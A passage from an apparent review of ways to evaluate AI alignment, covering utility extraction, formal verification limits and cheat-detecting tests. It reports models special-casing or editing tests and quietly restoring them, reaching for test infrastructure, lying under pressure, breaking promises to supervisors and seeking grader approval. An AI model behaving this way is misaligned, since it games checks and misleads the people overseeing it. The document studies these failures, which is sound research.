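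In one example, a car can be safe, unsafe or in an accident. A car that always drives slowly stays safe, so its state never changes and it scores 0. A car that drives fast when safe can become unsafe, which scores −0.2, and then have an accident, which scores −0.4. Its average score over four possible paths is about −0.22, so the slow rule is better aligned with safety. The same calculation for efficiency could favor the fast rule, which would make the trade-off between safety and efficiency explicit.

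The score has serious weaknesses. It counts all paths as equally likely, so a one-in-a-million accident weighs as much as an ordinary trip. It also averages changes, so a rule that left a car in the accident state for ever would score 0, the same as a rule that kept it permanently safe. Barez and Torr acknowledge the assumption about paths and that it is impossible to list every path in a large world. They report no empirical test. The score also covers only the rule, so someone still has to find out whether the agent obeys it.

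*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) learns a separate reward function for each value from people. It assumes that people largely agree on what serves a value such as safety or efficiency but weigh the values differently. Its algorithm sorts people into groups, each with its own weights, and trains a policy for each group. The paper measures error by discordance, the share of pairs of action sequences that two rankings put in a different order. One minus the average discordance between people and their group's ranking measures how well the groups represent them. Discordance depends only on order, so the scale of the rewards doesn't affect it. It would also let an evaluator report which group an agent serves badly instead of a single average. So far the researchers have tested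 the method in two simulated worlds.

### Language models have no reward function to read

All of these comparisons require a reward function for the agent, and a language model doesn't contain one that anybody can inspect. Developers can instead compare the reward function used in training with the intended one. This is worth doing before training, because learned reward models fail when a policy optimises them too hard. But the trained model doesn't necessarily pursue that reward, so a small distance between the two functions is evidence about the training and only indirectly about the model.

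Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to recover something similar from the model's choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. To each outcome they fitted a utility, the decision theorist's term for a number that expresses how much an agent wants it. In their model the utility varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ², and the chance of choosing x over y is

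Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The fit improved with the models' general ability. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

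Some of the fitted utilities were alarming. They implied that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The same model may deny having such preferences when asked directly. If the method works, it could find faults that no rater would notice in any single answer.

However, small errors in the fitted utilities become large errors in the exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues fit a curve of the form a ln N + b to the utility of N lives, separately for each country. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the power (difference in b)/a, so a shift in b of only 0.7a doubles the rate.

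A more basic criticism is that the choices themselves are unstable. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) had 30 models choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, then swapped the order of the options or relabelled them from a and b to x and y. It argues that a model whose answer flips is reacting to the form of the question rather than expressing a preference. Changing the scenario around the same choice moved some models' answers by more than 20 percentage points and hardly affected others. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared the values implied by a model's short and long answers, and found that how well they agreed depended considerably on the number of arguments in the long answers.

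Mazeika and colleagues partly anticipated this. They asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picks the first option is counted as indifferent. But pooling can also hide the fact that a model follows more than one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that several rankings together predict a model's choices better than one does. Suppose a model follows the ranking A, B, C in 60% of its runs and the reverse in the other 40%. The pooled majorities favor A over B, B over C and A over C, with no cycles. An agent built on this model would still pursue the opposite goals in 40% of its runs.

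Models may still have stable preferences despite these results, since the low rate of cycles would be hard to explain otherwise. But the results do mean that an evaluator should fit the utilities on some wordings and check whether they predict choices on others, for each kind of outcome that matters, before calculating any distance from the target. Even a stable result only describes what the model picks when asked, and the model may act differently, as o3 did when it carried out a plan it could recognise as unwanted.

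## Proving that a system meets a formal specification

A proof can show that a system meets its specification on every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody has tested. *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program, which we trust because we can prove that it puts every list in order, not because it has sorted many lists correctly. To prove something similar about an AI system, we would need a mathematical statement of what the system must do.

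### What a proof would consist of

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building AI systems that come with a proof of safety or a reliable upper bound on the risk. The first author worked at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The proposal has three parts:

- The *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
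- The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The *verifier* produces evidence, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes.

For the coding agent, the specification could be that no file outside the project folder ever changes. The world model would describe how each command, including those that start other programs, affects the computer's files. The verifier would show that no sequence of commands the agent can issue changes a file outside the folder. Without a world model, we could prove statements about the text of the commands but not about their effects on files.

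The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, the guarantee holds over n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. For a job of 1,000 commands with ε at one in 10,000, that minimum is about 90%, even if the proof is flawless.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications, world models and verifiers by how much safety each would provide. Their scale for specifications runs from 0 to 7. Ratings by human judges are at level 1, hand-written formal rules for limited properties are at level 3, and level 7 would encode everything people might want in every context. The scale for world models runs from having no model, through learned simulators that nobody can inspect, to models that experts have fully audited or derived from physics. The scale for verifiers runs to 10, with ordinary testing near the bottom. Strong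 guarantees start at level 8, where the tester knows how much remains unchecked after a finite time.

### Two requirements for the coding agent

The rule that an agent never writes outside a given folder is easy to state formally. For every command the agent can issue, every file outside the folder must have the same contents before and after the command runs. Enforcing this doesn't require understanding the language model, because a small separate program checks each command the agent proposes and runs it only if it meets the rule. The proof is about that program, so it remains valid when the developer replaces the model.

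Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, tested this kind of gate on file operations in a sandbox. Before allowing an action, the gate used the proof-checking language Lean to check formal conditions on the situations before and after it. The gate blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil injected, short of the goal of 95% but more than the 28% blocked by a list of forbidden command patterns. It blocked no legitimate deletions. The remaining third of the unsafe actions got through because the written conditions did not cover them, not because of a fault in the proofs, and the missing clauses could be identified from the log.

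As of 2026, researchers working on guaranteed safe AI seem able to prove narrow, hand-written properties of the software around a model, but they have no comparable guarantee for a general-purpose agent as a whole.

Even with a perfect proof that it follows the folder rule, the agent could still misbehave. The twelve lines that special-case the tests comply because they are inside the folder. Deleting the whole project or sending customer records to another computer would also comply. The agent could write a harmful script inside the folder for a colleague to run elsewhere, and whether this breaks the rule depends on how far the world model follows the consequences. The proof also assumes that the hardware works as described. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

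"Does not mislead the user" has no agreed formal statement. Suppose the agent correctly reports that all twelve tests pass. The report still misleads a programmer who takes it to mean that the prices are right. A formal rule would have to represent what the programmer believed before and after reading the message, which of those beliefs were false, and how much the message contributed to them. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar problem with harmful advice. A specification could refer to the advice's actual consequences, which would require a very detailed world model, or to what the system believes about them, which would require a reliable way of extracting its beliefs. With either approach, people would still disagree about borderline cases.

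A narrower rule could require every statement about test results to match the test log. We could verify that, but the special-casing agent would pass. Alternatively, the specification could use a trained classifier to decide which messages are misleading. A proof would then guarantee only that the classifier never flags the agent's messages, so the agent could still deceive in any way the classifier misses.

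### What researchers have proved about neural networks

Most work on verifying neural networks analyzes the network itself instead of adding a gate around it. Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which add up their weighted inputs and output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A typical property to verify is that the network's output stays above 0.5 for every input in a given range.

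Interval bound propagation is a fast method that starts with the range of each input and calculates, layer by layer, a range for each unit's output. The true values always lie within these ranges, so the method never certifies a false property. But the ranges are often too wide because the method treats the units as independent. If two units both output x, and x is between 0.5 and 1, the difference between them is always zero, but the method calculates a range of −0.5 to 0.5.

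Agarwal tried this method on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units. The output was supposed to be at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. The method proved this for regions covering up to 49% of that square of inputs, but was inconclusive for regions covering 64% or more. For the whole square, it could guarantee only that the output was at least 0.0002.

This mostly shows how loose the method is, though Agarwal presents it as confirming a general limit on verification. Thirty-two units divide the plane of possible inputs into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each, so a computer could check the property exactly in a moment. The network was also only 95% accurate, so the property may be false near the edge of the square.

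Exact solvers such as Reluplex and Marabou analyze these pieces. Their running time can grow exponentially with network size, but Agarwal considers them practical for moderately sized components, such as embedded controllers and classifiers with a limited range of inputs.

### Proofs built from an understanding of the mechanism

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used knowledge of how a network works to shorten proofs about its performance. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it has learned. The researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with about 8,300 weights, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are only about 17 million possible inputs, so they could also run each model on all of them and learn its exact accuracy.

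The models had learned to attend more to larger numbers and then copy whatever they attended to. Increasing a number by one multiplied the attention it received by about 3.4. Gross and colleagues used the models' structure to prove that if a model correctly handles certain simpler sequences, each with at most three distinct numbers, it also correctly handles the full sequence. Shorter proofs used more of this explanation of how the models work, for example by grouping all numbers well below the largest. The proofs assumed the worst case for anything the explanation left out.

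| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check the simpler sequences | About 34 million | 95.31% |
| Group the small numbers as well | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one technique for adding up bounds | About 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. But some of the shorter proofs guaranteed almost nothing, because worst-case assumptions accumulate. In one calculation that multiplied several matrices, each approximation had a small error, but the bound on their combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

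Later work has extended the approach to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks with one hidden layer that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Its proof ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Two earlier teams had published conflicting explanations of such networks, and neither was enough to prove a useful bound. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studied networks that add numbers on a clock face, and aims for bounds that can be computed in time proportional to the number of weights.

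Researchers had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate them with a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe activity in all of a model's layers using one shared list of features. In a test on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the method gave informative bounds for single layers of one type but not for the whole model.

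In the proof, error carries over from each layer to the next. If a layer can magnify a difference by at most a factor of K, the error after it is at most K times the error before it, plus whatever error the layer adds. With K = 3, an initial error of 0.001 could grow to 59 after ten layers. Much of the added error comes from several features acting on the same unit. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the largest feature's average share of a unit's input from 30% to 80%, but made its description of the model about 20% less accurate.

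Normalisation layers, which rescale a model's activity, can stop this growth. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the fact that the squares of d normalised numbers add up to d, so none of the numbers can be larger than √(d − 1). This limit is the same however many layers came before. But the limit is loose. With d = 768, it allows values up to about 28, while the typical size is 1.

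So far, the proofs based on mechanisms concern accuracy on tasks with known answers, in networks far smaller than those behind chatbots. The method would work with any other formal measure of performance, but someone would first have to write one for the behaviour being studied.

### How hard verification is in general

Suppose an agent runs a program inside the folder and, if the program finishes, writes a file outside the folder. If we could always tell whether such an agent breaks the folder rule, we could also tell whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs, which makes the question *undecidable*. Rice's theorem (1953) extends this result to every property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or none do.

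*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to alignment. The theorem assumes that programs have unlimited memory and time, and it rules out only a procedure that gives the correct answer for every such program. A language model with fixed numerical precision and a limited context is not such a program, because it can receive only a finite number of texts. Checking them all is still impractical, since 100,000 possible tokens and a context of 1,000 tokens give 10^5,000 texts.

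For ReLU networks, the question is decidable but can take extremely long to answer. Both Agarwal and Großmann cite a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether a given range contains an input whose output meets a linear condition, such as being below 0.5. A proposed input is easy to check. But unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can always settle the question in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

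*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that the problem remains NP-complete when every layer has only four units and the sets of permitted inputs and target outputs are convex. Limiting a network's width therefore doesn't make the worst case easier if the network can be deep. Großmann also cites a 2026 result by Bergsträßer and colleagues that verifying simple properties of a simplified kind of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete, so even the memory required can grow exponentially.

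*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) shows that checking whether a policy is perfectly safe, meaning that it causes no harm on any input, is coNP-complete. The proof turns a logical formula with m true-or-false variables into a policy. The policy reads a value for each variable, then acts safely if the formula is true and harmfully if it is false. It is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2^m combinations of values. A single combination that makes the formula false quickly disproves safety, but no known method can always confirm in polynomial time that no such combination exists.

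This result assumes that the system is flexible enough to represent any such formula and that one unsafe input counts as failure. Yao also assumes that a higher error rate never lowers the risk and that society tolerates less risk from more capable systems. These two assumptions explain why someone might demand perfect safety, but the proof does not depend on them.

Yao argues that the result also applies when some failures are acceptable, but the theorem covers only tolerances below the smallest possible non-zero failure rate, so it still effectively allows none. With 50 variables and all combinations equally likely, the tolerance would have to be below about one in 10^15. Yao says that a requirement of one failure in a billion is in the hard region for sufficiently complex systems, but by the paper's own formula that region shrinks as systems become more complex. At a tolerance of one in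 a thousand, the 3,000 clean tests calculated earlier would be enough, however long the formula being tested is.

Agarwal combines results of this kind into a trade-off between three properties. A verification procedure is *sound* if it never certifies a misaligned system, *complete* if it certifies every aligned one, and *tractable* if it always finishes in polynomial time. A procedure can have any two of these properties, but none can have all three over the full range of inputs.

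| Property given up | What the procedure still offers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | Correct answers, perhaps after an exponentially long time | Exact solvers |
| Completeness | Quick certificates that are always correct, but not for every safe system or every input | Interval bound propagation |
| Soundness | A quick verdict on every system, which may be wrong | Scores from a reward model |

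The trade-off assumes that alignment depends only on what a system computes, that some systems are aligned and others are not, and that the procedure must handle a broad class of systems. For ReLU networks, it also assumes P ≠ NP. Agarwal's first version also assumed that two systems could give identical outputs on every input and still differ in alignment, which contradicts the assumption that alignment depends only on what a system computes. The revised version rests on two other arguments, about computing time and about how little a limited number of queries can reveal.

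Gumbau Mezquita derives the same trade-off from logic. If the specification language is expressive enough, checking a single fixed, finite system is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, which is probably harder than NP-complete. Checking a specification against every possible finite configuration is undecidable. If a safe system can rewrite itself in ways that make it unsafe, no algorithm can always tell beforehand whether the next change will do so.

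### Why some systems can still be verified

These theorems concern procedures that must work for every system in a broad class, including the hardest, but an individual system may be easy to verify. For example, we can see that the formula "A or not A" is always true without trying each value of A. Großmann, who doubts that alignment can be solved, also says that the results are worst-case and do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify.

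Yao replies that worst cases matter more for advanced AI, because a capable system with bad aims will look for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. This is a good reason to check every input. But the theorems are about the systems that are hardest to verify, and searching for loopholes does not in itself make a system harder to analyse. Somebody could deliberately build a system that is harder to analyse, though. Dalrymple and colleagues cite a method for hiding a backdoor in a network so that detecting it without the trigger is cryptographically hard.

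A developer can instead build a system that is easy to check. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) proposes starting from components that always finish running and have the required property, then combining them only in ways that preserve both. Alignment then becomes decidable, though checking it may still take too long. Gumbau Mezquita objects that a certificate for one finite system does not extend to whatever the system might turn itself into. That is a serious problem for systems that rewrite themselves freely, but an evaluator with one system on known hardware can require a new certificate after each change.

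Evaluators can also leave the search for a proof to the developer. Finding a proof may be very hard, but Dalrymple and colleagues say that a program of a few hundred lines can check one. If the developer can't supply a proof, the system does not get a certificate. This will exclude some safe systems, which reduces usefulness but not safety.

Often, verifying the agent's output is enough. Dalrymple and colleagues, for example, describe an AI system that translates programs from one programming language to another, with a proof that the original and the translation behave identically. In the shipping example, the firm could require a proof that the function returns the price in the tariff table for every valid order. The twelve lines would fail this requirement, whatever the agent had been trying to do. The proof would apply only to that function, so it would provide little evidence about how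 the agent behaves on other tasks.

### Have the proofs only moved the difficulty?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI argue that the verifier is the easier part and that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Even with a perfect model of physics, we could not work out whether a new molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that we have to learn from data. Specifications have a similar weakness, because a formal definition of "harm" is a proxy and can fail under heavy optimisation like any other proxy.

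Dalrymple and colleagues make three replies about the world model. First, it can include uncertainty, although the guarantee will be weaker where knowledge is poor. For instance, the model can list everything a user might do, rather than predict what the user will do, and the system must then be safe in each case. Second, they argue that if an AI system can plan reliably enough to be a serious danger, a sufficiently accurate model of the world must be possible. Third, they argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

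The second reply is the weakest. A system can cause harm by finding one plan that works, but a verifier has to rule out every such plan, which requires a much more complete model. And if the proof has to allow for everything a user might do, including copying the agent's code into any other system, hardly any claim about harm can be proved. The third reply is correct but incomplete. People can examine and dispute a written assumption, but tests in real use need no model of the world for the situations they cover, so they can reveal effects that nobody thought to include in one.

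Dalrymple and colleagues defend the use of formal specifications by arguing that most other approaches also need some formal objective, and that useful specifications are already feasible for narrow tasks, such as building a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. They expect AI systems to help with harder specifications by suggesting candidates, criticising them and finding cases where two candidates conflict. This could expose many mistakes before anyone relies on a proof, though people would still have to decide which candidate is right in those cases.

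## Building tests that need no human rater

Most AI systems come with no proof of how they will behave, so evaluators have to test them. They can do this without human raters if they set up a situation in which an aligned system and a misaligned one would produce different observable results, and decide in advance which result counts as a failure. The script that compares the shipping function with the tariff table is one such test.

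Cheating and lying are harder to verify than a wrong price, because an honest mistake can produce the same output. Researchers have addressed this problem by setting tasks that nobody can pass honestly, comparing two answers from the same model, and changing the information a model has about its grader, the automated process that scores its work.

### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

Suppose the firm changes one of the twelve tests to expect a price that contradicts the tariff table, and tells the agent that the table takes priority. A function that follows the table will now fail that test. If the agent's function passes all twelve, the firm can tell that the agent has broken its instructions without anyone reading the code.

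*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in two public collections of programming tasks. It used 103 tasks from LiveCodeBench, each of which requires a single function, and 349 from SWE-bench, which involve repairs to real programs with many files. In the "one-off" version of a task, one test requires a wrong result. In the "conflicting" version, the original test stays and an altered copy requires a different result, so the two tests contradict each other. A language model wrote the alterations. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any altered test that passed with the known correct solution or with no repair at all.

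GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models edited the tests despite an instruction not to. Others wrote code that treated the test inputs as special cases, or counted how often the test had called a function so that the function could return two different results for the same input. In one case GPT-5 returned an object that counted as equal to any piece of text.

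Cheating rates depended heavily on the instructions. On LiveCodeBench tasks whose tests conflicted with the specification, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with loose instructions and 1% of the time with strict ones, which told it to stop and point out any faulty test. o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the strict instructions. The loosest instructions asked the model to follow the specification and also to pass all the tests. It could not do both, so a pass under those instructions is weaker evidence of cheating. But the contradictory request cannot fully explain the high rates, because both models still cheated more than 85% of the time when the researchers removed the demand to pass the tests.

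Cheating also fell when the researchers let models end a SWE-bench task by asking for human intervention. On the conflicting version, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. An evaluator who reports a cheating rate therefore also has to report the exact instructions and any ways the model could end the task without solving it.

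The score counts only cheats that succeed, so a model that tries to special-case a test and fails scores the same as one that refuses. The score also covers only impossible tasks, so it is weak evidence of how often the model cheats on tasks it could solve honestly.

### What newer models do with them

Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran the LiveCodeBench tasks on three of Anthropic's recent models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 90 one-off tasks (43%), Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 90 and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 60. Sonnet is neither the strongest nor the weakest of the three, so cheating did not simply rise or fall with ability. All the successful cheats were special cases. None of the models passed a conflicting task, but that may not be a sign of honesty, because a single special case cannot satisfy two tests that contradict each other. Sixteen of the 55 cheats that Ghosh examined were already in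 the first version of the code, before the agent had run any tests, so repeated failure does not explain those sixteen.

One extra sentence in the instructions made a large difference. On the same 60 one-off tasks, Sonnet cheated this often:

| Added sentence | Cheats out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
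| Do not special-case tests | 1 |

Ghosh then offered Sonnet a second command line, which he falsely described as unrecorded, to test whether it would cheat there. It cheated in 4 of 60 tasks, but never through the second command line. The plain prohibition reduced cheating more than any threat of review did. This suggests that the risk of being caught was not the only reason for the reduction, although the experiment could not separate that risk from other explanations.

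Anthropic has its own set of impossible coding problems. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5% of them, and on 20.0% when told not to. Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0%, and on 37.5% when told not to.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) looked for cheating on twenty ordinary coding tasks and came to a more reassuring conclusion, that the problems people had reported with Claude models are resolved in recent ones. The Claude model it tested was Opus 4.8. The tasks were solvable, so there was less reason to cheat. Unlike impossible tasks, ordinary tasks also need somebody to decide what counts as cheating. In one task, every model triggered the detector by searching the system's installed packages, which the paper excused because the task was to repair a faulty build.

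Both studies used programming tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined sometimes tried to cheat. A configuration error made one task impossible. The model working on it wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's test infrastructure, and set off a security alert.

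Asking a model whether it cheated is simpler than building an elaborate test, but the answer is useful evidence only when the model confesses. In Ghosh's experiment, models asked for a final report admitted the special case in all 55 cheats, though Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned it in any of their 52 before being asked. In AISI's tests, however, models did not consistently admit what they had tried, and they called it wrong less than half the time.

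The agent must also be unable to alter the evidence. In three of Ghosh's runs, Sonnet changed the faulty test, ran it, and restored the original with its next command. The final files showed no trace of the change, and only a log that the agent could not edit recorded it.

### Comparing what a model says with what it believes

Tests for lying need a different design, because a false statement may only show that the model is misinformed. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants someone else to accept as true. It therefore compares a model's statement with the model's own belief instead of with the facts.

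The test has three steps and uses 1,500 examples. Each example concerns a checkable claim, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%).

1. A pressure prompt, which a person wrote, puts the model in a situation where a false answer would serve some purpose, such as a press statement or a grant proposal.
2. In separate conversations, neutral questions ask for the same fact. The tester repeats the direct question three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, adds two related questions. If the answers are inconsistent, the model counts as having no belief.
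3. A second language model works out which answer each reply commits to, and a program compares them.

If the model says the rate was above 5% when asked neutrally but below 5% under pressure, it has lied. If it says below 5% both times, it is wrong but honest. Comparing the neutral answer with the true figure gives a separate score for accuracy.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but also to lie more (the correlation for honesty was −0.60). A test of factual knowledge would therefore have ranked many of these models in the wrong order for honesty. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. No model gave a clearly honest answer in more than 46% of examples.

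Many later models do better. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, scores range from about 42% to 96%. Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning scores 95.3%, and an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 55.9%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card, gives 95.4% for that model, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes it as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to assert something it knows is false when it judges the harm to be low.

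These percentages are easy to misread. The honesty score is the share of examples in which the model did not lie, so a model that evades every question scores 100%. Suppose a model lies in 30 examples out of 100, answers honestly in 40, and evades or has no consistent belief in the other 30. Its score is 70%, but it lied in 43% of the examples where it either lied or answered honestly. Scale Labs puts the share of evasions and missing beliefs at about 25–35%, so the difference matters in practice. In a comment on the forum post *The MASK Benchmark*, a reader proposed comparing only honest answers with lies. The benchmark's creators replied that their appendix has a variant that leaves out missing beliefs but keeps evasions. Reporting lies, honest answers, evasions and missing beliefs separately would avoid this disagreement.

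Another weakness is that the test assumes an intention to deceive instead of checking for one. About a third of the unpublished examples are requests to continue a misleading draft or produce disinformation. The user may know that the text is false, in which case the model is helping the user lie rather than lying to the user. A developer might want to forbid both, but a target that covers only honesty towards the user would not count helping the user lie as a failure.

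Ren and colleagues also measure only false statements, so a model that misleads by omission passes. If a model gives the same falsehood under pressure and in the neutral conversation, they classify the model as mistaken. To catch a model that consistently hides its beliefs, evaluators would need other evidence, perhaps from its internal activity.

An evaluator could apply the same idea to the coding agent. After the agent tells the programmer that the pricing function works, the evaluator gives a fresh copy of the agent the code without any context and asks what the function returns for an order outside the twelve tests. If the copy answers "zero", the agent probably knew enough to see that its report was misleading.

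### Changing what a model believes its grader wants

Neither design shows why a model behaves well, because an agent that tries to serve its users can produce the same results as one that tries to satisfy its grader. Højmark and colleagues developed a test that distinguishes the two.

Reward-seeking can be defined as the degree to which a model's behaviour would change if its beliefs about what the grader rewards changed and nothing else did. This covers models that want reward for its own sake and models that seek it for another purpose, such as avoiding further training. It excludes models that have picked up rewarded habits without any idea of a grader. The definition applies to particular kinds of task, since a model may think about graders when it writes code but not when it chats.

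When an experiment stated the grader's preference in the prompt, the models recognised the prompt as a test. One checkpoint (a copy of a model saved partway through training) reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. GPT-5.5 also treated the choice as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. In both cases, the good answer is weak evidence of the model's motive.

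Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it on invented documents. These read like style guides, meeting transcripts and news articles from a world in which, for example, OpenAI's code grader prefers single quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. The documents describe only what each party prefers, not how any AI model behaves, because the model might otherwise copy that behaviour.

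1. Choose two behaviours that exclude each other, such as writing text in single or double quotation marks.
2. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers the first and another party prefers the second. Train another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same tasks, without mentioning the preferences, and count how often each shows the first behaviour.
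4. Subtract one rate from the other. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents need to include a second party with the opposing preference. In early trials with only one party in the documents, models drew conclusions about what everyone else wanted. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law required a certain coding style and inferred that the leadership must want it too. Similarly, a model that learns only that the grader likes single quotes may use them because it assumes users like them as well. Stating that users prefer the opposite rules out that explanation.

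A difference in percentage points would understate changes near 0% or 100%, so the researchers measure most gaps in log-odds. If p is the rate of the first behaviour when the grader prefers it and q the rate when the grader prefers the alternative, the gap is

ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q)).

On this scale, a change from 50% to 73% and one from 95% to 98% both count as about 1.

### Trying the method on models with known aims

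Højmark and colleagues first checked that they could use the gap to identify a model's aim correctly when they already knew that aim. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. They then ran the procedure with every pairing of these parties and EU law, which they added as a party no coding model should care much about.

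On short Python problems, the method correctly identified which party each of the three models pleased. The grader-pleasing model showed a gap of 81 percentage points when the documents set the grader against the users. On three other sets of coding tasks, the method also worked for the models that pleased the grader and the leadership, but on all three it showed the user-pleasing model slightly favouring the grader over the users.

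The researchers attribute this to the model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and their other checks showed that the training to please users had worked least well on it. The trained model had still moved in the right direction compared with the original. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result. It also means that a small gap in the grader's favour does not prove that a model puts the grader first, so comparing versions of a model is safer than relying on a single reading.

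Two more of the models tested came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which had trained gpt-oss-120b and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks until both learned to cheat by editing the test files. On short Python problems, the average gap in favour of the grader's preferred way of building lists rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood's staff already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had become the more reward-seeking of the two. Since the documents concerned only coding style and did not mention the cheats, the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned to seek the grader's approval and not just to edit test files.

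### What reinforcement learning did to o3

The main experiment used four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairings of parties, three features of coding style and two directions of preference. They tested the copies on 14 coding evaluations.

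On average, the gaps in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever party the grader was compared with. The gaps between the users, the leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on the short Python problems and on a task about promises, but weaker and less certain on a set of ethical dilemmas and on longer agentic exercises.

The choice of quotation marks matters little, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty. In the promise task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but then needs the tool to finish the job. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. The other set swapped what the grader rewards and what the leaders want. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

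| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. The late checkpoint's reasoning sometimes included both the leaders' wish for honesty and the prediction that the tests would fail without the tool, and the model broke its promise anyway. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a regulatory report.

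The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise nearly 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so the documents did not turn an honest model into a dishonest one. The change in its behaviour came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents brought the rate of broken promises well below its starting level. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty and promises made the model more honest, regardless of who was said to want honesty. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate.

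### How far to trust the gap

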